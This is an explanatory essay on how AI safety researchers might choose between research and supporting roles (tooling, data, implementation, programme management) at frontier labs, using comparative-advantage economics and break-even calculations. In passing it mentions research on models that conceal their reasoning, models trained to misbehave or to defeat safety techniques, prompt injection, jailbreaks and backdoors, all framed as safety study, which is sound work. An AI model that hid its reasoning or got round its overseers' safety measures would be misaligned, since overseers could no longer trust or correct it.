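# Comparative advantage in AI safety work: choosing between research and supporting roles inside AI labs

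## Research and supporting roles inside an AI lab

AI companies employ researchers to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. These researchers depend on colleagues who write the software that runs the experiments, gather and check data, put safety measures into live products, keep projects on schedule, and sell what the company makes. People trained in research can do many of these jobs, and managers sometimes ask them to. Whether they should agree depends partly on comparative advantage, or what each person gives up by doing one task instead of another, and partly on how much the research needs the supporting work.

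In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning has spent two years on a company's safety team, studying whether language models conceal their reasoning. The team's software for running experiments breaks often, and everyone loses days to it. Her manager asks her to spend the next year rebuilding it. In the same month, a director elsewhere in the company offers her a year working on the product whose revenue funds the team. She is a competent programmer and a better researcher. She could also refuse both and continue her research.

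### What a frontier lab is, and what its safety researchers do

Her employer is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in summer 2024, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. The list changes as companies overtake one another.

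Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by making their goals and behaviour reliable. Capabilities work makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists seven topics for the company's safety researchers. One is "scalable oversight", the search for ways to keep a model honest and helpful once it surpasses the people who check it. Another is building "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study how the misbehaviour arises. Other researchers assess new models before release or look for defences against misuse. A typical project is to train a language model to defeat the lab's own safety techniques and measure how well it does.

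Much of this needs a frontier lab's resources. Rohin Shah, a leader of the AGI Safety & Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, wrote in a February 2025 hiring post that access to frontier models and a great deal of computing power allowed research that would be hard to do elsewhere. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Team members mostly choose their own projects, but they must convince Shah that a project could plausibly reduce risk, and they must find enough collaborators. He described the work as "roofshots" rather than moonshots. Somebody has to foresee that a fairly obvious piece of work will be necessary, and the team then has to execute it well. If he is right, much of safety research is execution, which helps explain why it relies so heavily on engineering.

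80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry out the research. Many contributors to experimental research are engineers. The guide also describes a smaller body of theoretical work, in which people prove theorems or develop mathematical frameworks. These theorists need little infrastructure, so the choice facing the researcher in the example arises mainly in experimental work.

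### A working week in each supporting role

A supporting role is a job that research depends on but that isn't itself research. Job advertisements list the duties of these roles but not how much time each one takes, so any account of a typical week based on an advertisement is an estimate, and probably a flattering one, because the lab is trying to recruit.

A tooling engineer might spend Monday watching a researcher launch a batch of experiments and noting each step he does by hand. By Wednesday she has a rough program that launches and monitors the batch. Two teams try it on Thursday, and on Friday she fixes the problems they found and repairs last month's tool. Anthropic's job listing for *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* includes similar duties, along with building interfaces for collecting human ratings of a model's answers and sealed environments for running code that a model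 has written. Anthropic wants at least five years of software engineering experience and doesn't require research experience. Both safety and capabilities researchers use the tools.

Tooling also includes the systems that test models. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* role, the engineer maintains tests that run while a model is training. Training runs can last several weeks, and during critical ones she coordinates the testing, watches for sudden drops in performance or safety, and reports results that influence how training continues. Here too, the same platform measures both what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

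Data work means collecting and checking the examples a model learns from, the labels that mark good and bad answers, and the test sets. Suppose a researcher wants several thousand conversations in which text on a web page tries to hijack a model (prompt injection). The data manager turns the request into written instructions, agrees terms with an outside supplier and reads a sample of the first delivery. She finds that two groups of labellers understood one instruction differently, so she rewrites it and sends part of the batch back. Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager* covers these tasks, which include managing suppliers, maintaining quality standards and turning a researcher's requirement into usable data. The people who supply the data may be specialists. Anthropic's *Program Operations Manager, Human Data* mentions clinical pharmacists, securities lawyers, physicists and philosophers.

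Data jobs are hard to class as safety or capabilities work. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt complained to 80,000 Hours about the lab jobs it recommended. He says its staff then removed a software job in a "Human Data Team" because it looked potentially more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had. He is a critic of the labs and of the job board, but the episode suggests that even people who screen such jobs for a living can misjudge one.

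Anthropic's *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards* describes implementation work as turning experimental safety techniques into systems that run reliably at scale. For example, a research team may have built a classifier that flags dangerous requests and works well on stored conversations but is far too slow for live ones. An implementation engineer first reduces the delay. She then writes automated tests and a rollback system, which restores the old version if the new one fails, and sets up alarms in case the classifier starts to flag the wrong things. This work calls for experience that few doctoral students have. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) requires five years of software development and three of testing, maintaining or launching software products.

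Operations and programme management consist largely of helping other people finish their work. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* runs two to four loosely defined projects at once for the alignment team, which works on making AI systems reliably follow human intent. The tasks include writing project plans, following up on a decision that three departments have each left to the others, scheduling meetings, tidying the project tracker and helping researchers who are stuck. OpenAI describes some of the work as "small, practical, or unglamorous".

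In Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards*, the programme manager draws up the launch checklist for a new model, makes sure the classifiers have enough computing capacity on every platform, and helps decide on the day whether to launch. She may have to be available early in the morning or late in the evening. Afterwards she tracks how often the classifiers wrongly flag harmless customers, and moves on to the next launch.

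A product manager decides what to build and for whom. Some work closely with safety researchers. Anthropic's *Research Product Manager, Model Behaviors* works with the Alignment Finetuning team on the character and behaviour of Claude, the company's model. In a typical week, she might read reports of bad answers, agree with researchers on which behaviour to change first, and coordinate the change across departments. Anthropic's *Lead Product Manager, Research* has a more commercial job, turning applied research into products that meet customers' needs. Judging by its title, Anthropic's *Product Manager, Claude Code Growth* is a plainly commercial post. The company also hires product managers for its safety work, as in *Product Manager, Safeguards (Cyber)* (2026).

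### The blurred line between researcher and engineer

These jobs overlap with research more than their separate descriptions suggest. Several titles on Anthropic's *Join our team* page join "research engineer" and "scientist" with a slash. Anthropic wants an Alignment Science applicant to be both, and the sample projects include building tools to test jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and writing scripts that produce test questions, which would be tooling and data work under another title. The company's interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, run experiments and also build tools for other teams, according to another Anthropic advertisement.

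Google DeepMind and OpenAI mix research and engineering in similar ways. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* is a role on a team that regards all its members as "members of technical staff" and expects everyone to be strong in both research and engineering. For *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind accepts three years of experience in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research. The duties of OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* include examining incidents, building data-processing systems and getting safety measures into large-scale training. OpenAI does not ask for previous safety experience. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* is for a team with roughly three researchers for every software engineer. Its members switch between research, engineering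 and analysis as a project demands, and they decide when to hand a prototype to a production team or abandon it.

Some tooling jobs also include research. The engineer in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform* role builds systems for colleagues who design reward signals, the scores a model learns from during training. Anthropic asks for prior research experience and lets the engineer join research projects when she has time.

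| Post | Lab | Background the lab asks for | Advertised yearly pay, before equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Anthropic | Engineering, and some experience of empirical AI research | $315,000–340,000 |
| Reward Models Platform | Anthropic | Prior research experience, strong Python | $315,000–340,000 |
| Research Tools | Anthropic | Five years of software engineering; no research | $300,000–405,000 |
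| Safeguards infrastructure | Anthropic | Five years of production machine-learning systems | $320,000–405,000 |
| Data operations | Anthropic | Three years in operations, consulting or management | $250,000–365,000 |
| Agent safety researcher | OpenAI | Strength in research or machine-learning engineering | $380,000–500,000 |
| Alignment programme manager | OpenAI | Four years in programme management or similar | $162,000–240,000 |

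The pay ranges may come from different dates and cover different levels of seniority, so small gaps between them aren't meaningful. Still, Anthropic offers identical pay for the Alignment Science post and the Reward Models tooling post, and pays tooling engineers with no research background on a similar scale. A job title is therefore a poor guide to how much research the job involves. The researcher in the example would learn more by asking her manager how many days a month she would still spend designing experiments, which may be none in a post like Research Tools.

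### Three ways in which research depends on other work

The role may supply an input, such as software, data or a test set, without which the research slows or stops. The safety team at Google DeepMind has a small engineering group that maintains infrastructure for its researchers, and Anthropic calls engineering a bottleneck in *Research Engineer, Interpretability*. To argue for the role on these grounds, one has to show that researchers would learn more, or learn it sooner, with one more person in it. A team can check much of this itself, for instance by counting the days its experiments lose to broken tools.

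Another kind of role may get research results adopted. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that publishes its findings and integrates promising techniques into the models OpenAI deploys. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability* announces a new group to make production models safer by using what researchers can read from their internal workings. If a finding exists but nobody has put it to use, an extra tool would not help. The argument for an adoption role has to show that, without the role, a safety measure would go unused, or enter service late or in a worse form, and that the measure reduces harm once in use.

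A role may also support safety research by bringing in money. For a product manager on a coding tool to help in this way, her work has to raise revenue, the company has to spend some of the increase on safety research, and that research has to do more good than any harm done by the product and by the rest of the spending. Each step needs its own evidence. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky thought that a careful and successful AI company could do a great deal of good, but that being careful and being successful were arguably contradictory aims.

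One job can have several of these effects. A programme manager who prepares classifiers for a launch gets safety research adopted and also helps the company release a product that earns money. Someone who defends such a job should say which effect they are relying on, because proof that customers pay for the product does not show that the classifiers work.

### One more person, and one year of a career

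Each of these arguments concerns the effect of adding one more person to a role, which economists call the *marginal* effect, as distinct from the total or the average. Suppose eight researchers complete 24 experiments a month, an average of three each. A ninth joins but has to wait for the same machines, and the total rises to 25. The average is still close to three, but the marginal researcher has added only one experiment. Similarly, a team may be unable to work without infrastructure and yet gain little from another engineer.

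In his hiring post, Shah guessed that enlarging his team at Google DeepMind by up to 25% would have about ten times the impact of increasing computing power by the same percentage. He added that if the team grew by more than 25% in a short time, the marginal person could make things worse. He offered no data for the factor of ten, and he was recruiting when he wrote the post.

How the researcher spends the year would also affect what she can do afterwards. Career capital means the skills, connections and reputation that make later work more valuable, and 80,000 Hours warns that newcomers may have to build it before they can get a safety research post. Anthropic hopes that Alignment Science applicants will have, among other strengths, a record of writing research papers and experience with large computing clusters and complicated shared code. A year of rebuilding the team's software would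 give her plenty of the engineering experience but probably fewer papers. A year on the product might add little to either, though she would get to know the people who decide what the company releases.

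## What comparative advantage means for a choice of role

The researcher whose manager wants her to rebuild the team's software is a better researcher than programmer, but that alone doesn't mean she should refuse. What's best for the team also depends on who else could rebuild it, how well, and what that person would otherwise be working on. She could be the best researcher in the group and still be the right person to leave research for a year. Economists first worked out why by thinking about trade between countries.

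### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The British economist David Ricardo explained comparative advantage in 1817, in a chapter called *On Foreign Trade*. In the text that Econlib reprints, making a certain quantity of cloth takes a year's labour from 100 men in England or 90 in Portugal, and making a certain quantity of wine takes 120 men in England or 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at both, but it still gains by making only wine and buying its cloth from England, because its workers can get more cloth by trading wine than by weaving it themselves.

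If each country makes one batch of each product, they use 390 man-years of labour in total. If England makes both batches of cloth and Portugal makes both batches of wine, they produce the same goods with 360 man-years, which is 30 fewer.

Ricardo noticed that it would be better still for English capital and labour to move to Portugal and make everything there, since the same goods would then take only 340 man-years. He thought this rarely happened because people dislike leaving home and putting their property under foreign laws. His argument for trade therefore depends on the restriction that the English stay in England, where they are best employed making cloth. In a research team, the restriction is usually that only so many people can usefully do each job.

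A note to the chapter applies the same reasoning to individuals. One man is better than another at making both hats and shoes, by 20% in hats and by 33% in shoes. Ricardo suggested that both would benefit if the better man made only shoes and the other made only hats.

### Four terms for comparing people and jobs

Someone has an *absolute advantage* at a task if they are better at it than someone else. Portugal had one in both cloth and wine.

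The *opportunity cost* of doing something is what one gives up by not doing the best alternative. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage* supposes that the basketball player Michael Jordan types faster than his secretary. Typing would still have a higher opportunity cost for him, because he would give up a large income from basketball, while she would give up only another secretarial job or a much lower salary playing basketball.

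Someone has a *comparative advantage* at a task if they can do it at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even if the other person does it better. England gives up 1.2 batches of cloth to make a batch of wine, while Portugal gives up about 0.9, so Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine and England has it in cloth. One party can have an absolute advantage at everything, but with two parties and two products, neither can have a comparative advantage in both, because whoever gives up less cloth to make wine must give up more wine to make cloth.

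The term "personal fit" comes from career advice. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines it as a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Someone who would get twice as much done as the usual candidate has a fit of 2. 80,000 Hours then multiplies the fit by the job's average impact to estimate how much good the person would do. 80,000 Hours' newer guide, *How to find the right career for you*, compares the person with the typical worker in the field instead.

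Personal fit concerns one job at a time. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* describes it as a measure of absolute advantage. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good.) Someone with a high fit for research would outperform the other candidates for a research post. Personal fit doesn't account for what those candidates could do elsewhere, which comparative advantage depends on.

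### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben work on a safety team that has room for one researcher and one tooling engineer. The numbers below are invented and show how much each person would contribute to the team's work in a year, on a single scale.

| | Research | Tooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

If Ana does research and Ben does tooling, the team gets 10 + 2 = 12. If they swap, it gets 8 + 6 = 14. Ana should take the tooling post, even though research is her stronger field and she is better at it than Ben.

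By moving to tooling, Ana gives up 10 units of research and produces 8 units of tooling, so she gives up 1.25 units of research for each unit of tooling. Ben would give up 6 units of research to produce 2 of tooling, or 3 for each unit. Ana therefore has the comparative advantage in tooling and Ben has it in research, mainly because he is so poor at tooling.

Ana's own output falls by 2 when she moves, but the team still gains because Ben's rises by 4 once he leaves a job he does badly. Ana may find this a strange reason to change jobs, and her record alone will make the move look like a mistake.

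The answer changes if the team can use two researchers equally well. Ana and Ben then produce 10 + 6 = 16 in research, the most they can produce together, so neither should leave research. This is equivalent to making everything in Portugal.

The case for moving Ana therefore rests on *diminishing returns*: each further worker in a role adds less than the one before. They are common because a team usually fills its most valuable gaps first. The example takes the extreme case, in which a second researcher adds nothing. On real teams, a second researcher adds something, but less than he would as the only one. Suppose Ben joins Ana in research and adds x. The total is 10 + x, which is more than 14 whenever x is more than 4. So if Ben adds more than two-thirds of what he would have produced as the only researcher, the team should have two researchers and leave the tooling post empty.

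Ben also has to be willing to move. If he stays in tooling whatever Ana does, she adds 10 by doing research and nothing by joining him, because the team has no use for a second tooling engineer. Even if she took over all his work and left him idle, the team's total would be only 8, compared with 12 if she stayed in research.

### 80,000 Hours' analysis

In 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018), Benjamin Todd works through a similar case in which Carlie and Dave are choosing between research and outreach. The first two columns of figures are Todd's, and the other two follow from them.

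| | Research | Outreach | Value lost by taking the research post | Outreach given up per unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both of them, both should do it, for a total of 11. If only one person can be useful in each role, Carlie should do outreach and Dave should do research, which gives 8. Swapping their roles gives 6. Dave ends up in research although he is worse at it than Carlie and would do four times as much good in outreach.

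Todd uses "single-player advantage" to mean the job in which someone would have the most impact, ignoring coordination with others. For Dave, this is outreach. Todd defines comparative advantage as the job with the most impact once people can coordinate, which for Dave is research. Dave's personal fit is better for outreach, where he is 57% as productive as Carlie, than for research, where he is half as productive.

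Todd's definition differs slightly from Ricardo's. Dave gives up 4 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Carlie gives up only 3.5, as the last column of the table shows. By the usual economic test, Carlie has the comparative advantage in research, yet the team does better with Dave in the research post.

The economist James Heckman explains the discrepancy in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”* (2023), his lecture notes on a 1957 paper by Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann. He considers workers and firms that can only be matched one to one. One worker would produce 1 at the first firm and 9 at the second, and the other would produce 2 and 11. Assigning by ratio would send the first worker to the second firm, since 9/1 is larger than 11/2, for a total output of 11. The opposite assignment produces 12. When each person fills exactly one post,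 the difference in output between the two posts is what matters, and ratios can mislead. Heckman still relies on opportunity cost, but for the whole post instead of for each unit.

Ratios are the right test when the team needs a fixed amount of work and people can divide their time. Suppose Carlie and Dave's team needs exactly one unit of research and can use any amount of outreach. Carlie could produce the research in half a year and give up 3.5 units of outreach, while Dave would need the whole year and give up 4, so Carlie should do it. If the team instead needs someone in a research post all year, it should be Dave. Both tests give the same answer for Ana and Ben. They also agree in the appendix to Todd's article, where Dave's outreach figure is 3 instead of 4.

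The appendix also shows that the result doesn't depend on the second person in a role being useless. Todd treats the figures as amounts of research and outreach and takes the square root of each total to get its value, so doubling research multiplies its value by only 1.4. Carlie should still do outreach and Dave research. The same formula gives a total value of about 5.3 if Ana does tooling and Ben does research, 4.6 if they swap, and 4 if both do research. Todd also tries a formula with increasing returns, in which each person in a role becomes more productive as more people join it. Under that formula, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach.

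### The conditions for considering other people's skills

Todd thinks comparative advantage deserves attention when the roles have diminishing returns or are complementary, people respond to one another's choices, and the available skills are a poor match for those needed.

Two kinds of work are complementary when having more of either makes the other more valuable, as may be true of tooling and research in a lab. Todd's example is a community of 30 Carlies and 30 Daves, who can either work directly on a problem or earn money to fund that work. Each direct worker costs $2. A Carlie produces 3 units of value in direct work or earns $4 to give away. A Dave produces 1 unit or earns $2. If all the Daves earn money, they can pay for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn the money instead, they can pay for everyone else, but the total is 60 units. The Daves should therefore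 earn the money, even though each earns half as much as a Carlie would.

How much people adjust to one another's choices depends on whether they hear what is needed, are willing to act on it, and agree about what is best. A manager with two employees can often arrange a swap within a week, but across the AI safety field, nobody can tell Ben to move because Ana has. Todd believed the effective altruism community was at least somewhat responsive, but he offered no measurement.

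Todd illustrates the mismatch of skills with a community that needs half its members in research and half in operations. If 70% are better suited to research, some of the surplus 20% should probably do operations. A safety team that recruits mainly people with doctorates may well be in this position. Someone may also need to take their second-best role when skills don't differ. Todd imagines two people with identical abilities who would both do better in outreach than in research. If each role has room for only one of them, one should still do research, and it doesn't matter which.

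Todd published the article as "research notes" to get feedback, and says he is unsure about many of the findings and even how to define the terms. He also suspects that diminishing returns are small at the margin in a large population, which would make comparative advantage matter more in a small team than in a whole profession. His evidence is a set of invented numbers and a few real cases, some from 80,000 Hours itself, so the article shows that a worse-fitting job can be the right one but not how often it is.

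### Why pay does not settle the matter

Ricardo's merchants can find the right trade by comparing prices. A merchant who can buy cloth in England for £45 and sell it in Portugal for £50 will export it. He doesn't need to know how many men it takes to make a batch of wine, or what else the weavers could have made.

Wages could in principle do the same for jobs. Heckman sets out a proof that some set of wages and profits supports the best assignment when each employer considers only wages and what each worker would produce for it. Suppose the research and tooling groups at Ana and Ben's lab hire separately and measure wages in the same units as output. If Ana costs 5 more than Ben, the research group prefers Ben, who produces 4 less but saves it 5. The tooling group prefers Ana, who produces 6 more for an extra 5. Any pay gap between 4 and 6 leads both groups to choose the right person. If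 the lab pays Ana and Ben the same, both groups want Ana, and their pay doesn't show which group needs her more.

Heckman's result assumes perfect certainty, no transaction costs, and an output that people can transfer to one another like money. Safety research meets none of these conditions. Nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, and a lab can't charge everyone who would benefit from a lower risk of serious harm. It can charge for a product, so a product job may pay well for reasons unrelated to safety. Todd writes that no efficient market for impact exists on a significant scale, and that if one did, people could simply take the job that paid the most.

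Labs don't set pay in the way the model requires either. Anthropic's Alignment Science post and its Reward Models tooling post have identical salaries, so someone qualified for both couldn't tell from the pay where she was needed more. Inside a company, managers mostly allocate people by asking them to take on work, as the researcher's manager did, and these requests reflect the manager's own view of what the team needs.

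### "Do what you're best at" and "I'm analytical"

"Do what you're best at" can mean doing the task at which you achieve most, which for Ana is research. It can also mean doing the task at which you are furthest ahead of other people. Ana is 1.7 times as productive as Ben in research and four times as productive in tooling, so on this second reading she should choose tooling. Both readings are incomplete because they ignore how many people the team can use in each role. If the team could use two researchers, Ana should stay in research however large her lead in tooling.

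The first reading seems to come naturally to people. *Math and language gender stereotypes* describes a large international study of 15-year-olds in which girls who were good at maths were more likely than boys to be even better at reading. The gap between each pupil's own maths and reading scores accounted fully for the difference between girls' and boys' interest in maths. These pupils seem to have compared their own subjects with each other more than they compared themselves with other pupils. That may be a sensible way to choose a subject at school, where one pupil's choice rarely leaves a gap for another to fill, unlike in a small team with two posts to fill.

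The other mistake, which Todd says he often hears, is to reason, "I'm pretty analytical, so I should do research rather than operations." The speaker is comparing herself with people in general, but almost everyone on a safety team is analytical, so the trait is little help in deciding who should do what. A less common skill, such as keeping a large software system running, may be a better guide. Todd reports that several people who could have done research went into operations instead and probably had more impact there.

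Todd also thought researchers might be needed even more than operations staff, and that anyone with a real chance of succeeding in research should pursue it, so this is not an argument for sending every doubtful researcher into a supporting role. But he warned that the standard for success in research is higher than it first appears.

People also make the opposite error of comparing themselves only with their friends. A researcher whose friends are brilliant researchers may decide that research can't be her comparative advantage, even though her skill is rare in the field as a whole. The right comparison is with the people who could take the post. If the manager will give the tooling job to one of three people already on the team, only those three matter, but if the manager would advertise it, the comparison includes anyone who might apply.

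### What anyone can know about other people's skills

Judging comparative advantage seems to require information that nobody has. To judge her fit for research, Ana needs to know roughly where she stands among researchers. To judge her comparative advantage, she also needs to know how good the others are at every other job they might do, and which of those jobs they would actually take. Todd concedes that this second judgment is much harder. He adds that the present allocation of people to jobs may be so far from the ideal one that a person should do something different from what she would do under the ideal.

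Labour markets don't reliably match people to the roles where they have a comparative advantage. In Shimer's (2005) model, workers in a large, anonymous market can't coordinate their applications, so two may apply for one job while an identical job attracts nobody. A researcher who leaves her post hoping that a suitable person will fill it runs a similar risk that nobody suitable will apply.

The best reply is that employers know some of what individuals don't. A hiring manager sees the other applicants, and a team leader has watched several people do the work. *How to find the right career for you* says employers are usually best placed to predict performance, and recommends applying for many jobs partly to find out what they think.

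Their predictions are still poor. The guide reports a review of hundreds of studies of selection tests, in which structured interviews did best. Their correlation with later job performance was 0.42, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance between workers. The correlation was 0.33 for short work samples and 0.07 for years of relevant experience. A manager who has worked with Ana for two years surely knows more about her research than an interviewer could, but she may never have seen Ana maintain software that other people depend on.

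Fairly small errors in the estimates can reverse the answer. If Ana's true value in tooling is 5 instead of 8, moving her gives 5 + 6 = 11, which is worse than leaving everyone where they were. The break-even value is 6, so overestimating her value in tooling by a third removes the whole gain. The estimates for Ben matter just as much, and Ana probably has less evidence about him than about herself.

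For this reason Todd advises people to start with the ranking they would make if they ignored everyone else, and to adjust it only as far as their evidence about other people justifies. That evidence is easiest to get when two people who know each other are considering the same two jobs. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and his colleague Matt each considered becoming its chief executive or taking well-paid work to fund it and similar organisations. They concluded that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd took the job, although earning money might have been his higher-impact option if Matt were left out of the comparison.

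The researcher with the broken software is in a similar position if her manager can name the colleague who would take over her research and has seen him do both jobs. If the manager can only say that somebody will probably cover it, the researcher has little reason to depart from her own ranking.

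## When tooling, data and implementation work adds more than another researcher

If the researcher rebuilt the software as her manager wants, the team would lose a year of her experiments, but everyone else would work faster afterwards. Whether the rebuild is worthwhile depends mostly on how many colleagues use the software and how much of their time it wastes, and a team can estimate both.

### Complementarity and bottlenecks

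When tooling and research are complementary, the value of a tool depends on how many researchers use it. Suppose a tool lets every researcher finish 10% more experiments. It adds a fifth of one researcher's output on a team of two and two researchers' output on a team of twenty, though the engineer does the same work in both cases. A new researcher also achieves 10% more on a team with the tool than on one without it.

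A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the whole team's output. Suppose the researchers can design 30 experiments a month but their software can run only 20. Another researcher would raise the number of designs to 34, but the team would still run 20. An engineer who raised the software's limit to 26 would add six experiments a month. A second engineer who raised it to 32 would add only four, because the team would have only 30 designs to run. A researcher would then be the more useful next hire.

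In practice, limits are less strict than this. When the software is overloaded, researchers drop their weakest experiments or run smaller ones, so an additional researcher still contributes something. But the bottleneck moves once a team hires people to relieve it, so a team that needs engineers in January may not need them by December. An engineer may also add nothing if the 20 experiments use the team's whole allowance of computing power, because better software would then help only by reducing how much each experiment needs.

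### The break-even rule

Take a team of n researchers who are equally productive, and call each one's annual output 1, so that the team produces n. One of them moves permanently to tooling, and her work raises the output of each remaining researcher by a fraction g. The team now produces (n − 1)(1 + g). This is more than n only if

g > 1/(n − 1)

If one person on a team of nine moves from research to tooling, each of the other eight must become more than 12.5% more productive for the team's total output to rise. The threshold falls to 2.5% in a team of 41 and rises to 50% in a team of three, and few tools increase productivity that much.

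A manager with a vacancy faces the same calculation. If the team already has eight researchers, a ninth adds 1 and a tooling engineer adds 8g, so the engineer is the better hire when g is above 12.5%. In both cases the threshold is one divided by the number of researchers who would use the tools. A tool that serves four teams of ten therefore has to help each person by only 2.5%, but no single team may be willing to give up a researcher for it, because that team would get only a quarter of the benefit. A director who oversees all four teams is better placed to decide than any of their managers.

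### How much time a tool can save

To estimate g, a team has to know how its researchers spend their time. Computer engineers do a similar calculation to find out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. They call it Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

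Suppose a researcher's project takes 100 days, 30 of which she spends launching experiments and fixing the ones that crash. If new software halves that time, the project takes 85 days, and she can do 17.6% more projects in the same period. If launching and fixing experiments had originally taken only 10 of the 100 days, the software would shorten the project to 95 days, and she could do 5.3% more projects.

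| Researchers before the move | Gain needed from each of the others | Is 17.6% enough? | Is 5.3% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | No | No |
| 9 | 12.5% | Yes | No |
| 21 | 5% | Yes | Barely |
| 41 | 2.5% | Yes | Yes |

Combining the two formulas gives a simpler test. The move is worthwhile if the tools save each researcher more than 1/n of her working time, which for a team of nine is 11.1%. If all nine were still doing research, the tools would have to save them more than one full-time job's worth of time in total.

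This also limits what even perfect tools can achieve. If nine researchers each lose 10% of their time to bad software, together they lose nine-tenths of a working year annually. If one of them moved to tooling and fixed the whole problem, the other eight would each produce 11.1% more, which is less than the 12.5% needed to make up for the lost researcher. A permanent tooling post would therefore reduce the team's research output, however good the engineer was.

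The researcher can do this calculation for her own team before she answers her manager. If nine people each lose three days in a 20-day month and the rebuild would save all three, the gain is 17.6% and the move is worthwhile. If it would save only half of that time, the gain is about 9% and she should stay where she is. People usually remember the worst week, so a month's log of lost days would be better evidence than asking them to estimate.

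### Unequal researchers, good ideas and lasting gains

The rule treats all researchers as equally productive. If the one who moves produces k times as much as each of her colleagues, their output must rise by more than k/(n − 1) to make up for the research she stops doing. In a team of nine, that's 25% if she is twice as productive and about 6% if she is half as productive. The required gain is smallest for the weakest researcher, but he isn't always the right one to move, because he may also be a poor engineer, as Ben was.

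Her ideas may matter more than her own experiments. If colleagues take their best projects from her, they will run more experiments once she leaves but learn less from each one. If her absence lowers the value of the other eight researchers' work by 10%, they must run 25% more experiments to make up for losing her. But quicker experiments can improve the ideas, because a team that gets its results in a day instead of a week can use each result to choose the next experiment.

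The rule also assumes a permanent move, whereas her manager has asked for one year. Suppose she finishes the software in that year and returns to research, and all nine of them are then 5% more productive. The team loses one researcher-year and gains 0.45 of a researcher-year each year after that, so it recovers the loss in a little over two years. If maintaining the software takes up a quarter of her time, the yearly gain falls to about 0.19 and recovery takes more than five years, by which time the team may well have replaced the software.

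Before agreeing to a temporary software post, a researcher should ask who will maintain the software after she returns to research. If she will, some of the work will continue after the post ends.

### What employers have said they lack

No lab appears to have published the measurements needed to apply this rule. The available evidence is mostly employers' statements about which people they find hard to hire, and those statements have changed over the past five years.

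Anthropic was short of engineers in 2021. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 the year before, and safety researchers could finally experiment on a system that performed surprisingly well at many tasks. Even a prototype now took serious engineering. In a public appeal for applicants, an Anthropic employee explained that these experiments required custom software, with some projects running to millions of lines of code, and that few people in AI safety had learned to build it. The company also wanted more researchers and operations staff, but its safety work was limited by a shortage of great engineers.

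Three years later, researchers who could run experiments well were in greatest demand. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, interviewed 31 people in the field for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024). It called strong experimenters who develop an existing line of research "Iterators", people who start new lines "Connectors", and people who help others do research "Amplifiers". The large labs wanted experienced Iterators with a background in machine learning to clear a backlog of experiments.

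Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, made a broader claim in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. He said there was now a great deal of "well-scoped object-level work". People doing it have a manager and a defined problem, and they find out whether their solution worked. In 2016, he recalled, people who wanted to reduce the risks of AI could either theorise or try to persuade others to care, and had little way to tell whether either was working. The interview covers 39 projects, including classifiers that block jailbreaks, defences against hidden backdoors in a model, and rules for how a model should behave when a user and a business customer want different things. These projects need lawyers, security specialists and operations staff as well as machine-learning researchers.

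If Karnofsky is right, some supporting jobs reduce risk directly, so their value isn't limited to the time they save researchers. He doesn't rank the projects on his list, and warns that it covers only what he happens to have seen. He advises people to pick several options that could plausibly be best and then choose by personal fit, since estimates of impact soon become too noisy to separate them. This advice suits an applicant who knows little about the other candidates better than it suits a researcher whose manager can name her replacement. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders.

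Later in 2025, two inquiries found shortages that had little to do with engineering. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the leaders of 38 organisations reported trouble finding excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, but they didn't list engineers. MATS held another 23 interviews in the last quarter of the year, and its *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* names senior researchers who can supervise others as a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each of them can guide only a few newcomers before the quality of the work declines, so an organisation with money may still hire nobody, or insist on people who can work alone. In BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers also had the most trouble finding people who could take charge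 of work independently.

If an experienced researcher moves to tooling and nobody else can supervise her three junior colleagues, the team loses part of their output as well as her own. Suppose each of the three produces a fifth less without her. In a team of nine, the remaining eight would then do the work of 7.4 researchers, and the new tools would have to raise that by about 22% to restore the team's original output. A manager who counted only the loss of her own experiments would set the threshold too low, at 12.5%.

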